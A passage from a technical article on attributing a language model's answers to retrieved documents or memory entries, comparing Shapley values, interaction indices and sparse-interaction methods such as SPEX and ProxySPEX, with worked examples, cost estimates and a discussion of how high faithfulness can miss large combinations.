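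When entries can suppress an output, positive and negative effects can also cancel. Suppose two pages give different founding years, and the model names a year if it sees one page but declines to answer if it sees both. Let v be 1 if the model names a year and 0 otherwise. Each page adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of 0. Add-one-in gives each page 1 and leave-one-out gives each −1, so both tests detect the effects that cancel in the Shapley value.

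### Ten documents and three small models

Computing the exact Shapley value requires v for every subset, which is 1,024 subsets for ten documents. Nematov and colleagues computed the exact values to find out how much the extra work helps. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general question-answering benchmark, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. Each question had ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one on a different topic. The models were versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and v was the log-probability of the model's original answer.

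They compared the exact values with leave-one-out and with four methods that test only 32, 64 or 100 subsets. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite fit an additive formula to the sampled values of v. Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley samples orders of arrival, and Beta Shapley changes how often it samples small and large subsets. With 100 subsets, the scores from Kernel SHAP and ContextCite correlated with the exact values at above 0.95.

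A second experiment is closer to the problem of removal. For each question, the experimenters tried removing every set of k documents, with k from 2 to 5, and found the set that lowered v the most. They then calculated what share of that set was among the k documents with the highest scores. The table gives the range of this share over the three models and four values of k.

| Method | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
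|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.70–0.80 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 subsets | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.83 |
| ContextCite, 100 subsets | 0.73–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, 100 subsets | 0.65–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Beta Shapley, 100 subsets | 0.56–0.66 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.52–0.62 | 0.65–0.76 |

Picking k of the ten documents at random would recover k/10 of the set on average, which is 0.2 for pairs and 0.5 for sets of five. For sets of five on Natural Questions, leave-one-out recovered 0.59 to 0.61, not much better than chance, while exact Shapley values recovered 0.74 to 0.78.

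The exact values missed between a fifth and nearly a third of the most damaging sets. They contain no sampling error, so more computation would not have reduced the misses. ContextCite, which used a tenth of the subsets, even did slightly better in one setting (0.82 against 0.79, for pairs with the Llama model). Nematov and colleagues attribute the misses to dependencies between documents, which is plausible, since a list of the best single documents need not contain the best pair. Their test measures the fall in log-probability, and a large fall does not guarantee that the model would stop giving the answer.

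### Why the linking document scores lower

A third experiment included the twenty invented question sets for joint necessity, along with twenty for redundancy and twenty for complementarity. Each context began with the two useful documents, followed by eight that did not help. A judge model marked 95% to 100% of the models' answers to the joint-necessity questions as correct. Even so, the document with the direct answer scored well above the document that linked it to the question, on average and for all three models. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues conclude in their slides on the study, *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, that the methods "under-value" linking documents.

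For exact Shapley values, a little algebra shows where the difference must come from. If the eight other documents have no effect, the gap between the two scores is

φ(direct) − φ(linking) = v(direct alone) − v(linking alone)

So the direct document scored higher because, as v measured it, that document alone did more.

The direct document may have done more because the answer repeats more of its text, but the study did not test this explanation. One question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. The linking document says that the most popular actor is Lyra Vael, and the direct document says that Lyra Vael commands a salary of about 50 million credits per major project. The model's one-sentence answer describes the actor in the question's words, names Lyra Vael and gives her salary almost exactly as the direct document does. Apart from the words of the question,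 the answer shares only the name with the linking document.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing the name in either document or both raises the log-probability of the answer by 5, and seeing the salary raises it by 20. Log-probability is a sum over tokens and the Shapley value is additive, so we can score the name and the salary separately and add the results. (Randl and colleagues also compute a Shapley value for each token and sum them for each document.) Each document gets 2.5 for the name, and the direct document gets all 20 for the salary, so the direct document totals 22.5 and the other 2.5. This value function doesn't require both documents for any of the gain, although a reader would need both to be sure of the answer.

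If this is right, the scores should become nearly equal when the model writes a fresh answer for each subset and v records whether that answer is correct. They might still differ slightly, because a model that sees only the direct document could guess that the well-paid actor it mentions is the popular one. In that case, the direct document really would contribute more on its own. Until somebody runs that comparison, the result is weak evidence that Shapley values undervalue a linking document, because the low score may come from the choice of value function.

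### Two claims about what the scores can show

Nematov and colleagues write that the Shapley axioms are "generally not satisfied" in their setting because the log-probability is non-additive. They take additivity to require that v(S) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) whenever S₁ and S₂ divide S between them. That is a property of some value functions, whereas the additivity axiom concerns what happens to the scores when we add two value functions for the same entries. The archive function fails their requirement, since A and B are worth 0 separately and 1 together, but its Shapley values still meet all four conditions. If v had to be additive across entries, Shapley values would be unnecessary, because add-one-in would give the same scores.

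The literature on the axioms does not require it either. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that they single out the value for any given game, by applying them to sums and differences of that game's own subgames. Young showed that one can even drop the additivity axiom. In its place he requires that an entry's score must not fall if what it adds to every set rises or stays the same, and with symmetry and efficiency this leaves only the Shapley value. (His proof covers games in which separate groups never lose by combining, so it leaves out redundant pairs, which Neyman's result includes.)

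Exact Shapley scores are correct for whatever value function v the experimenter chose, joint effects included. It is easy to think that joint effects break the Shapley axioms, because "additive" has several meanings in this field. Randl and colleagues use it for scores that sum to the difference between the output and a baseline, which game theorists call efficiency. Chen and colleagues say that their trained value function does not meet all the Shapley axioms, but the axioms apply to the scores, not to v. Someone who thinks joint effects break the axioms might look for a value function with fewer of them, or distrust the scores. Scores estimated from a sample of subsets can violate the axioms, and so can scores computed with a v that varies randomly between calls.

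The other claim is that the documents' utilities, meaning values of v, can't distinguish complementary documents from duplicates. This is true of single scores, since both pairs get 1/2 and 1/2 in the table of patterns. It is false if we also use v for the pair, because the joint surplus, which takes only four values of v to compute, is −1 for duplicates and 0 for complementary documents. Nematov and colleagues had all four values for every pair, because the exact Shapley calculation covers every subset.

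Their illustration of complementarity is also a poor test. The question is which two functions an invented loom performs, and each document describes one of them. They measured the log-probability of the answer they print, which is only that the loom "performs two functions", without naming either. The score is therefore weak evidence of which document supplied which function. They end their slides by suggesting Shapley interactions, which score groups of documents as well as single ones, as a possible way forward.

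## Interaction indices: scoring groups of entries

The joint surplus is 1 when the model needs both entries and −1 when either is enough, so it distinguishes two cases that the Shapley value does not. It equals what A adds when B is present minus what A adds when B is absent. Mathematicians call it a second difference because each of those amounts is itself a difference.

Other entries in the context can alter the result. For entries i and j and a set T of other entries, the second difference is

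Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

In the archive case D (the canteen's hours) never matters, so each pair has only two contexts to check.

| Pair | Third entry absent | Third entry present |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 |

The note (A) and the history page (B) work together while the plaque report (C) is absent. Once C is present, A no longer needs B. B and C have no joint effect until A is added, and then each can replace the other.

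A negative difference can also come from inhibition. If A and B together give the code and the notice F suppresses it, the difference between F and the pair is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for two redundant entries. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured such differences between a robot's inputs at different stages of a task and interpreted a negative value as a sign of either redundancy or suppression. The single scores distinguish the two, because a redundant entry enables the output when added to an empty context and an inhibitory entry does not.

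### Dividends

The dividend of a set is the part of v that belongs to the set as a whole and to none of its smaller subsets. To calculate it, start with the smallest sets and work up, each time subtracting what the smaller subsets already account for:

a(S) = v(S) − the sum of a(T) over all smaller sets T inside S

In the archive case, v(∅) is 0 and each entry alone is worth 0, so those dividends are 0. For the set {A, B}, written AB, v is 1 and the dividends of the smaller sets are 0, so the dividend is 1. AC also gets 1, for the same reason. For ABC, v is 1 but the dividends of the pairs sum to 2, so the dividend is 1 − 2 = −1. BC and every set containing D get 0. These dividends are the coefficients in v = [AB] + [AC] − [ABC], which we used earlier to derive the Shapley values.

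The −1 only corrects the double count and does not mean that the three entries suppress the output. It is also a third difference, because adding C lowers the difference for A and B from 1 to 0.

The dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so the dividends contain the same information as v. When v is always 0 or 1 and v(∅) is 0, they also identify the combinations that enable the output. A minimal sufficient set has a dividend of 1, because v is 0 for all its proper subsets, and a set that contains no sufficient set has a dividend of 0. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the sets with nonzero dividends that contain no smaller set with a nonzero dividend, here AB and AC.

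But redundancy makes the full list long. If eight pages gave the founding year, A together with any group of those pages would have a dividend of 1 or −1, giving 255 nonzero dividends for one fact. Dividends also magnify errors in v. The dividend of a set of s entries combines 2ˢ values of v, so if the values have independent errors of equal size, the dividend's error is 2^(s/2) times as large. A pass rate near 50%, measured over ten runs, has a standard error of about 0.16. A dividend for five entries built from such rates would have a standard error of about 0.9, although the output's value is at most 1.

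### Four indices and their values for the archive

An interaction index summarizes the dividends with fewer scores. An index of order two, for example, scores only single entries and pairs. Four indices from game theory and machine learning differ in how they spread the dividends of larger sets over the smaller groups.

To compute the Shapley interaction index for a pair, we treat the pair as a single item and put it in a random order with the other entries. We measure the pair's second difference given the entries before it, then average over all orders. C comes before the item AB in half of the orders, so AB scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. AC also scores 1/2, and BC scores (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2.

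The Banzhaf interaction index averages over all sets of other entries with equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each entry was present. For AB, the only other entry is C, and the average is again 1/2. The other two pairs also get the same scores as before. These two indices can score a pair differently only when some set of four or more entries has a nonzero dividend.

The Shapley-Taylor index of order two scores a single entry by what it adds to an empty context, which is 0 for each of A, B and C. For a pair, it orders all the entries at random, treating the two as separate entries, and measures the pair's difference in the presence of the entries that come before both. The score is the average over all orders. With three entries, the one outside the pair comes before both members in a third of the orders. AB therefore scores 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, as does AC, and BC scores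 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3.

Faith-Shap uses the scores to predict v. The prediction for v(S) is v(∅) plus the scores of all the single entries and pairs inside S. The index is the set of scores that minimizes the weighted squared error of these predictions while keeping them exact for the empty and full contexts. For the archive, the single entries get 1/6 each, the pairs AB and AC get 1/2 each, and BC gets −1/2. The predictions are 1/6 for each entry alone, 5/6 for AB and for AC, −1/6 for BC and 1 for ABC. The predictions for the six subsets between the empty and full contexts, which have equal weight here, are therefore each off by 1/6. The Shapley-Taylor scores predict the single entries exactly but are off by 1/3 for every pair, which doubles the total squared error.

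| Index | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

All four indices give A a positive score with each source of the year, and give the two sources a negative score with each other. These scores can distinguish cases that have the same Shapley values. For example, if entry G states the code outright, then A, B and G have the same set of three Shapley values as A, B and C. But G's Shapley interaction with A and with B is −1/2, because G can replace them, whereas A's interaction with B and with C in the original case is 1/2.

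Pair scores also help when the context holds A, its copy A2, B and C, where all four entries have the same single scores. The Shapley interaction is 1/3 for any pair with one copy of the note and one source of the year, and −2/3 for the pair of copies and for the pair of sources.

### What each index was designed to preserve

In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) wanted to extend the Shapley and Banzhaf values from single players to groups. They observed that a player's value is an average and does not explain why the player is worth that much. They presented interaction as a new concept in cooperative game theory, but Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that Guillermo Owen had already defined the same index for pairs of players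 in 1972.

Grabisch and Roubens set three conditions that resemble Shapley's. The scores must be linear in v, entries with identical roles must get identical scores, and an entry that contributes the same amount to every context must have no interaction with anything. Many indices meet these conditions, so they added a fourth, recursive condition. The interaction of A and B must equal A's score when B is always present minus A's score when B is absent. In the archive case, A has a Shapley value of 1 when B is always present, because A then completes the code by itself. When B is absent, A shares the credit with C and gets 1/2. The interaction of A and B is therefore 1/2, as in the table.

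Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive condition technical and "tailor-made", and show that an easier one can replace it. Under that condition, if somebody cuts note A into two halves that mean nothing without each other, the interaction between the halves must equal the score the whole note had. The Shapley interaction index does give the halves 2/3, which is A's Shapley value.

The Banzhaf interaction index extends the Banzhaf value, which, unlike the Shapley value, keeps the total score the same when two entries are merged into one. A and B have Banzhaf values of 3/4 and 1/4, and a single note combining them gets 1. Their Shapley values add up to 5/6, but the combined note's Shapley value is also 1. This could matter for a memory store because agents merge and split their notes.

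Neither of these indices keeps efficiency, the condition that all the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley values already add up to that total, so including pair scores changes the sum unless they cancel out. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) replaces the recursive condition with efficiency. It also requires that combinations larger than the largest groups the index scores contribute only to the scores of those largest groups. A three-way AND therefore adds to the pair scores of an order-two index but not to the single-entry scores. The paper illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using a sum of three independent effects of 1 each plus an effect of size c that needs all three inputs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair c/3, a total of c.

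*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) keeps efficiency but objects that the Shapley-Taylor index assigns too much of the total value to the highest-order interactions and scores single entries only by what they do alone. Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v under a certain weighting of the subsets, and *Faith-Shap* extends this approximation to include pairs and larger groups.

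The main illustration of Faith-Shap is a task for eleven people. A person working alone achieves nothing. A group of two or more earns 1 per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group because some pairs do not get on. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the task. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as though people helped each other, and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

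### Choosing an index for a hazardous combination

In their survey of methods that score single inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. The same is true of interaction indices, but the axioms their designers disagree about have little to do with hazard. Efficiency is useful for dividing a payment, but someone who wants to know which entries enable an output loses little if the scores add up to 3/2.

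Whether an entry or a pair is enough alone matters much more. In the task for eleven people, Faith-Shap's 0.95 is a good summary of what a person adds to a typical group, but it doesn't reflect the fact that nobody can do anything alone, as the Shapley-Taylor score of 0 does. In the archive case too, Faith-Shap gives 1/6 to entries that are useless alone. Below the highest order, Shapley-Taylor scores are simply the dividends, which Tsai and colleagues regard as a defect but which is an advantage for this purpose.

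A second example supports the same conclusion. Suppose one note gives the first half of the archive code as 18, another gives the second half as 74, and a third says that the two halves add up to 92. Any two notes give the code, but no single note does. For each pair, the second difference is 1 without the third note and −1 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average these two values, so every pair gets 0. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each note 1/3, as if each had supplied a third of the answer. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each note 0.

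Dhamdhere and colleagues use this case, a majority vote among three, to criticize the Shapley interaction index. Fujimoto and colleagues caution that an index of zero means only that the group's members have no simultaneous interaction on average. Here each of the three pairs is sufficient even though its index is zero, so a reviewer who looked only for high pair scores would miss all of them.

These are reasons to prefer the Shapley-Taylor index, or the dividends themselves when the entries are few and v is not too noisy. But a positive Shapley-Taylor score at the highest order does not prove that the pair is enough on its own. When three entries are all needed, each pair among them scores 1/3, the same as in the example with the code's two halves. The experimenter can check whether a pair is enough by looking at v for that pair alone, a value already used in calculating the pair's dividend.

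### Pair scores fade as the combination grows

In a k-way AND, the model produces the output only when all k entries are present. Only the full set of k entries has a nonzero dividend, and an index of order two can represent that dividend only through the scores of pairs. The table gives the score of each pair.

| Entries needed | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
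|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| k | 1/(k − 1) | 1/2^(k − 2) | 2/(k(k − 1)) | 6/(k(k + 1)) |

A pair's second difference is 1 only when the other k − 2 entries are present. For the Shapley interaction index, the pair counts as one of k − 1 items and must come last, which happens in 1/(k − 1) of the orders. For the Banzhaf index, each of the other entries is included with probability 1/2, so all k − 2 are present with probability 1/2^(k − 2).

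So a large combination can rank below one with a much smaller effect. Suppose a harmful answer requires all of ten entries, and two other entries have a joint effect that raises the probability of some unwanted answer by 12 percentage points. If v counts either answer and the effects add, that pair scores 0.12 on the Shapley interaction index. Every pair among the ten scores 0.11, although the ten together take the harmful answer from impossible to certain. On the Banzhaf index, the ten would be almost undetectable, since each pair scores 0.004, far below the sampling error of any pass rate that is practical to measure.

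Adding up the pair scores doesn't solve the problem, because ten necessary entries form 45 pairs, whose Shapley interactions total 5 for an output worth 1. In an AND of three or more entries, Faith-Shap also gives each single entry a negative score. With three entries the score is −1/6, which could be mistaken for inhibition, although no entry ever lowers v. The negative scores offset pair scores that add up to more than 1.

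Copies also weaken pair scores. With eight sources of the founding year, the Shapley interaction between A and any one source is 1/8, because that source matters only if it arrives before the other seven. Between two sources, it is −1/56. A store with one necessary note and many copies of a fact therefore produces many small scores, even though any one copy would complete the combination.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for estimating interactions in long inputs, reports on the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On average, more than 80% of the subsets that leave out one member of these interactions were also among the strongest. This finding is useful for searching, but it does not show that a large combination contains smaller ones that work. The paper measures interactions with the Fourier coefficient,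 which compares the average of v over inputs containing an even number of the group's members with the average over inputs containing an odd number. A pure k-way AND has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every subset of its k members, so it would score 100% on this test even though none of its smaller subsets enables anything.

The direct remedy is to score larger groups. For a pure k-way AND, the dividend of the whole group is 1 for any k, and an index that goes up to order k also gives the group 1. But there are many groups to score. Ten entries form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 groups of four.

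### Averages over contexts that never occur

Like the Shapley value, most of these scores have the weakness of averaging over contexts that may never occur in the system. If a retriever always returns ten entries, the context in which the model answers gets only a ninth of the weight in a pair's Shapley interaction. Grabisch and Roubens averaged over contexts because players can join many different coalitions, and comparing a pair only with its members alone would ignore the other coalitions. That reason is weaker when the same ten entries always arrive together.

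An obvious alternative is to measure the second difference in the actual context, with all the other retrieved entries present. Fujimoto and colleagues show that this is also a proper interaction index, with its own axioms. They call it the external index, and they call the dividend the internal index because it measures the interaction with no other entries present. For the archive, the external index is 0 for AB, 0 for AC and −1 for BC, as in the right-hand column of the table of differences at the start.

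This version has a direct use in deciding what to delete, because

effect of removing i and j together = leave-one-out score of i + leave-one-out score of j − Δᵢⱼ(all the others)

For B and C this is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so removing both stops the output. The measure also does not fade as the combination grows. If the context holds ten entries and all ten are necessary, every pair has a difference of 1 at the full context, where the Banzhaf index gives 0.004. (Leave-one-out would find those ten entries anyway, since it gives each of them 1.)

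But a difference measured only at the actual context can miss combinations that an average over contexts detects. At the full archive context, the difference for AB is 0, although A and B are enough to produce the code. If the notice F is also present, every difference among A, B and C is 0, because there is no output to change. The Shapley interaction of A and B is still positive. The pair difference also fails when there are three copies of an entry, since removing any two leaves the third. At the full context, it finds breaking sets of at most two entries, much as leave-one-out finds only those with one.

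Contexts that do not occur today can also occur later. Somebody may delete C or F, or another question may retrieve A and B without them. Kim and Park report both kinds of measurement for their robot, an average over contexts and the difference with all other inputs intact. Across 30 manipulation tasks, they found that for pairs with a negative interaction, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the experimenters had replaced the earlier one. A measurement with everything in place would have understated what the later input could do. (They say that their average does not approximate the Shapley interaction index. If they drew every context size equally often, and every context of a given size equally often, the two would have the same expected value.)

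An average can also use only realistic contexts. In the general class of indices that Fujimoto and colleagues describe, the weights on the contexts can be any probability distribution, so an operator could weight each context by how often the retriever delivers it. The index would then lose symmetry, since two entries with identical effects on the model could get different scores if the retriever delivers them alongside different entries. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) takes a related approach and extends the indices to games in which some groups of players cannot form.

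As with the values of single entries, retrieval logs alone are not enough to calculate such an average. A retriever that always returns ten entries never produces two contexts that differ only in whether A is present, so the experimenter has to create some contexts by removing entries.

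## What it costs to detect joint effects

Testing each subset of the entries takes at least one model call. Ten entries have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, so computing exact Shapley values, dividends and interaction indices soon becomes impractical. Methods that use fewer calls test only some of the subsets, and the choice of subsets affects which combinations they miss.

### Counting calls

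One way to make fewer calls is to test only small removals. The table lists the number of calls needed to test the full context and every removal up to a given size.

| Entries | Singles and pairs | Singles, pairs and triples | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 20,876 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | about 10³⁰ |

Removing each entry alone and each pair finds the breaking sets with one or two members. Adding each entry alone and each pair to an empty context takes the same number of calls and finds every sufficient set of that size. Neither search finds larger sets.

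In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) computed exact Shapley values for sets of eight Amazon reviews that a model summarised to answer a shopper's question. GPT-4o wrote a summary for each of the 255 non-empty subsets and scored each summary four times. This cost about $1.30 per question, or half a cent per subset.

The reviews were short, and longer entries cost more. Suppose a context holds 50 entries of 200 tokens each. The 1,276 calls for singles and pairs would then use about 12 million input tokens. Ye and Yoganarasimhan quote 2025 prices of $1.313 per million tokens for GPT-4o and $0.021 for a small Llama 3 model. At those prices, the calls would cost about $16 with GPT-4o or 26 cents with Llama 3, excluding the cost of the answers. Testing every subset of only 20 such entries would cost about $2,750 with GPT-4o. That model is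 now old, but these figures scale in proportion to the price per token.

Butler and colleagues switched off subsets of an 8-billion-parameter model's parts and tested it on 120 multiple-choice questions. They report that each subset took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor. At that speed, 1,276 subsets would take 36 minutes and a million would take about 20 days. The tests are independent, so they can run in parallel on more processors.

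These sums are affordable for investigating one worrying output, but not for every answer a busy service gives. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate that exact values for 400 million questions a month would cost $520 million with GPT-4o and over $8 million with the Llama model.

### Random subsets and additive formulas

Kernel SHAP and ContextCite, the two additive fits mentioned earlier, differ in how they draw their random subsets and how they fit the formula.

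Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by weighted least squares. It gives the subsets of size s a total weight proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), so nearly empty and nearly full contexts count most. With these weights, fitting all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values, while fitting only a sample of them gives estimates.

ContextCite includes each entry in a subset with probability one half, so a typical subset holds about half of them. It fits the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits a long context in which only a few sentences matter, because the fit then needs few calls.

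Including each memory on a coin toss is a poor way to find a large combination, because all k members of a k-way AND are present in only one draw in 2ᵏ on average.

| Entries needed | Draws that contain them all | Weight of each entry in the best additive fit | Share of the variation in v that the fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.06 | 16% |
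| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.002 | 1% |

With 100 draws, an experimenter has a 96% chance of seeing a five-way AND succeed at least once, but only a 9% chance for a ten-way AND. One success would not be enough to identify the members, because if the context holds 50 entries, the successful draw contains the ten members and about twenty others. Each further success rules out about half of the remaining non-members, so isolating the ten takes around six successes, or 6,000 draws. Even with many draws, each member's weight is so small that LASSO may well set it to zero.

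Kernel SHAP draws large combinations more often because it gives nearly full contexts high weight. With 100 entries and subsets drawn in proportion to its weights, about 23% of draws would contain every member of a ten-entry combination. But its additive formula has no term for a combination, so its scores, like exact Shapley values, cannot distinguish ten entries that are all necessary from ten copies of one entry.

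The experimenter can also change the probability of keeping each entry. With a probability of 0.9, all ten members are present in 35% of the draws. But these draws seldom remove every copy of a redundant entry. If a note has two copies, both are absent from 1% of the draws, compared with 25% at a probability of 0.5. No single probability is good for finding both large ANDs and redundancy.

### A search for a few large coefficients

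An additive formula could include a term for every group of entries, but with 100 entries there are 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that only a few groups matter. It uses the Fourier coefficients described earlier, each of which compares v over subsets containing an even number of a group's members with v over subsets containing an odd number.

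The method first scores 256 subsets, chosen by a rule so that a transform turns their scores into 256 totals. Each group's coefficient goes into exactly one total. If few groups have large coefficients, many totals will contain only one large coefficient, but the total does not show which group that coefficient belongs to.

To identify the group behind a coefficient, the experimenter picks some entries and repeats the 256 calls with those entries switched from present to absent or the reverse. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the switched entries. After several repetitions with different sets of entries, the experimenter can identify the group from the pattern of sign changes. The experimenter chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, so the group can still be identified if noise reverses a few signs.

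The whole procedure runs with three different ways of assigning groups to totals. Whenever a coefficient is found, the program subtracts it from the totals that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in one of them. The number of calls is roughly

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

or about 25,000 for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. Butler and colleagues put the cost for 100 inputs at about 20,000 calls. That is four times the cost of removing every single and pair, but the search covers groups of up to five.

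The 5 in the formula sets this limit. Kang and colleagues prove that their basic decoder identifies a group if its members and the wrong signs total at most 5. It can therefore tolerate three wrong signs when identifying a pair, but none when identifying a group of five. They also use a decoder that considers how clear each sign is and can correct more errors. They chose 5 because the interactions they found usually had fewer than five members.

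SPEX was tested on film reviews, using a small classifier called DistilBERT, and on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The inputs were words or sentences, and those left out of a subset were replaced with a placeholder rather than deleted. The main measure was faithfulness, the share of the variation in v over random subsets that the fitted formula reproduces. SPEX improved faithfulness by up to about 20% over methods that score each input separately.

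The HotpotQA test most resembles a memory store, because its questions need facts from several articles and people have labelled the sentences that supply them. SPEX recovered more of the labelled sentences than two other interaction methods, with fewer calls. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was the three labelled sentences.

A ten-way AND violates the assumption that few groups matter. It has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024, and they must share only 256 totals. They would also be hard to detect, because if the score from each call has a random error of 0.1, each total has an error of about 0.006, six times the size of one coefficient. A five-way AND has coefficients of 1/32, or about 0.03, which is well above that error.

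### Fitting trees to the answers

Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, reduces the number of calls by replacing the structured search with a learned model. They draw subsets by coin toss, record v for each, and fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts v by checking whether one entry is present, then another, and so on. Boosting adds many small trees in turn, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The Fourier coefficients can then be computed exactly from the trees with no more model calls, and about 200 of them were enough to match the trees' accuracy.

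The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n subsets for n inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls for 100 inputs. In sentiment classification and image captioning, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls. Because fitting the trees also takes time, it ran only about three times faster in sentiment classification and five times faster in image captioning.

The tests used DistilBERT on 20 film reviews, the image-text model CLIP on 50 captioned images, and small Llama models on 50 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. The paper's main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but its appendix lists a 3-billion one. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. LASSO also stopped improving as the number of calls grew, as one would expect if its additive formula were the limit. When the experimenters removed the inputs each method ranked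 most influential, ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more.

The trees work well because the subsets of a strong interaction are usually strong too, a pattern reported earlier that the paper calls hierarchy. A tree chooses one entry at a time, so it can find a group only if some single entry in it makes a difference on average.

An AND has this property, as noted earlier, and a little algebra gives the size of its coefficients. Let a be 1 if A is absent and −1 if A is present, and let b be the same for B. Then (1 − a)/2 is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and the AND of the two is

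(1 − a)/2 × (1 − b)/2 = 1/4 − a/4 − b/4 + ab/4

The single entries and the pair all have coefficients of size 1/4. With k entries, the same multiplication gives 2ᵏ coefficients of size 1/2ᵏ, one for every subset of the group. A tree can therefore split first on any member, and the remaining AND then has one fewer member and coefficients twice as large.

The two pages with conflicting founding years, described earlier, lack this property. The model named a year only when it saw exactly one of them, so v is (1 − ab)/2. Apart from the constant, only the pair has a nonzero coefficient. Neither page makes any difference on average, so a tree has no basis for choosing its first split. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did badly on similar functions, which contained joint effects of groups of five but no effects of smaller groups.

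Hierarchy does not rule out large ANDs, but it helps little when the starting effect is tiny. Among 5,300 random subsets of 100 entries, a five-way AND would succeed about 166 times and a ten-way AND about five times. Those five successes would narrow the search, because only about three of the other 90 entries would be present in all of them. But a model tuned to predict typical subsets could easily treat the five high scores as noise.

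The evidence that hierarchy is common has a related weakness. Butler and colleagues tested for hierarchy on 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. They ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9 and examined only the coefficients it had found, so any large combination that SPEX missed could not count against the claim.

### A good fit that misses the combination

Faithfulness above 0.9 sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with missing the most important combination in the context. Suppose one ordinary entry raises v by 0.2 whenever it is present, and ten other entries together raise it by another 0.8. Over random subsets, the ordinary entry contributes a variance of 0.2²/4 = 0.01. The ten-way AND contributes only 0.0006, because it almost never succeeds. A formula that includes the ordinary entry and ignores the AND would have a faithfulness of

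0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.94

With the full context, v is 1, but the formula gives about 0.2. The formula is still accurate on average because the ten entries have no effect in nearly all the subsets being averaged.

The test data may not include any successes. Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness on 1,000 random subsets per sample, and there is a 38% chance that a ten-way AND succeeds in none of them. Kang and colleagues used 10,000, which would contain about ten successes, too few to move the average much. Ignoring a five-way AND, by contrast, would lower the faithfulness to 0.34, a drop that would be easy to notice.

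High faithfulness is therefore good evidence about small combinations but poor evidence about large ones. One can also check the formula with little extra compute by comparing its predictions with v for the full context and for contexts with one or two entries removed. In the example, the full-context comparison alone would reveal the error.

### Reading the entries instead of removing them

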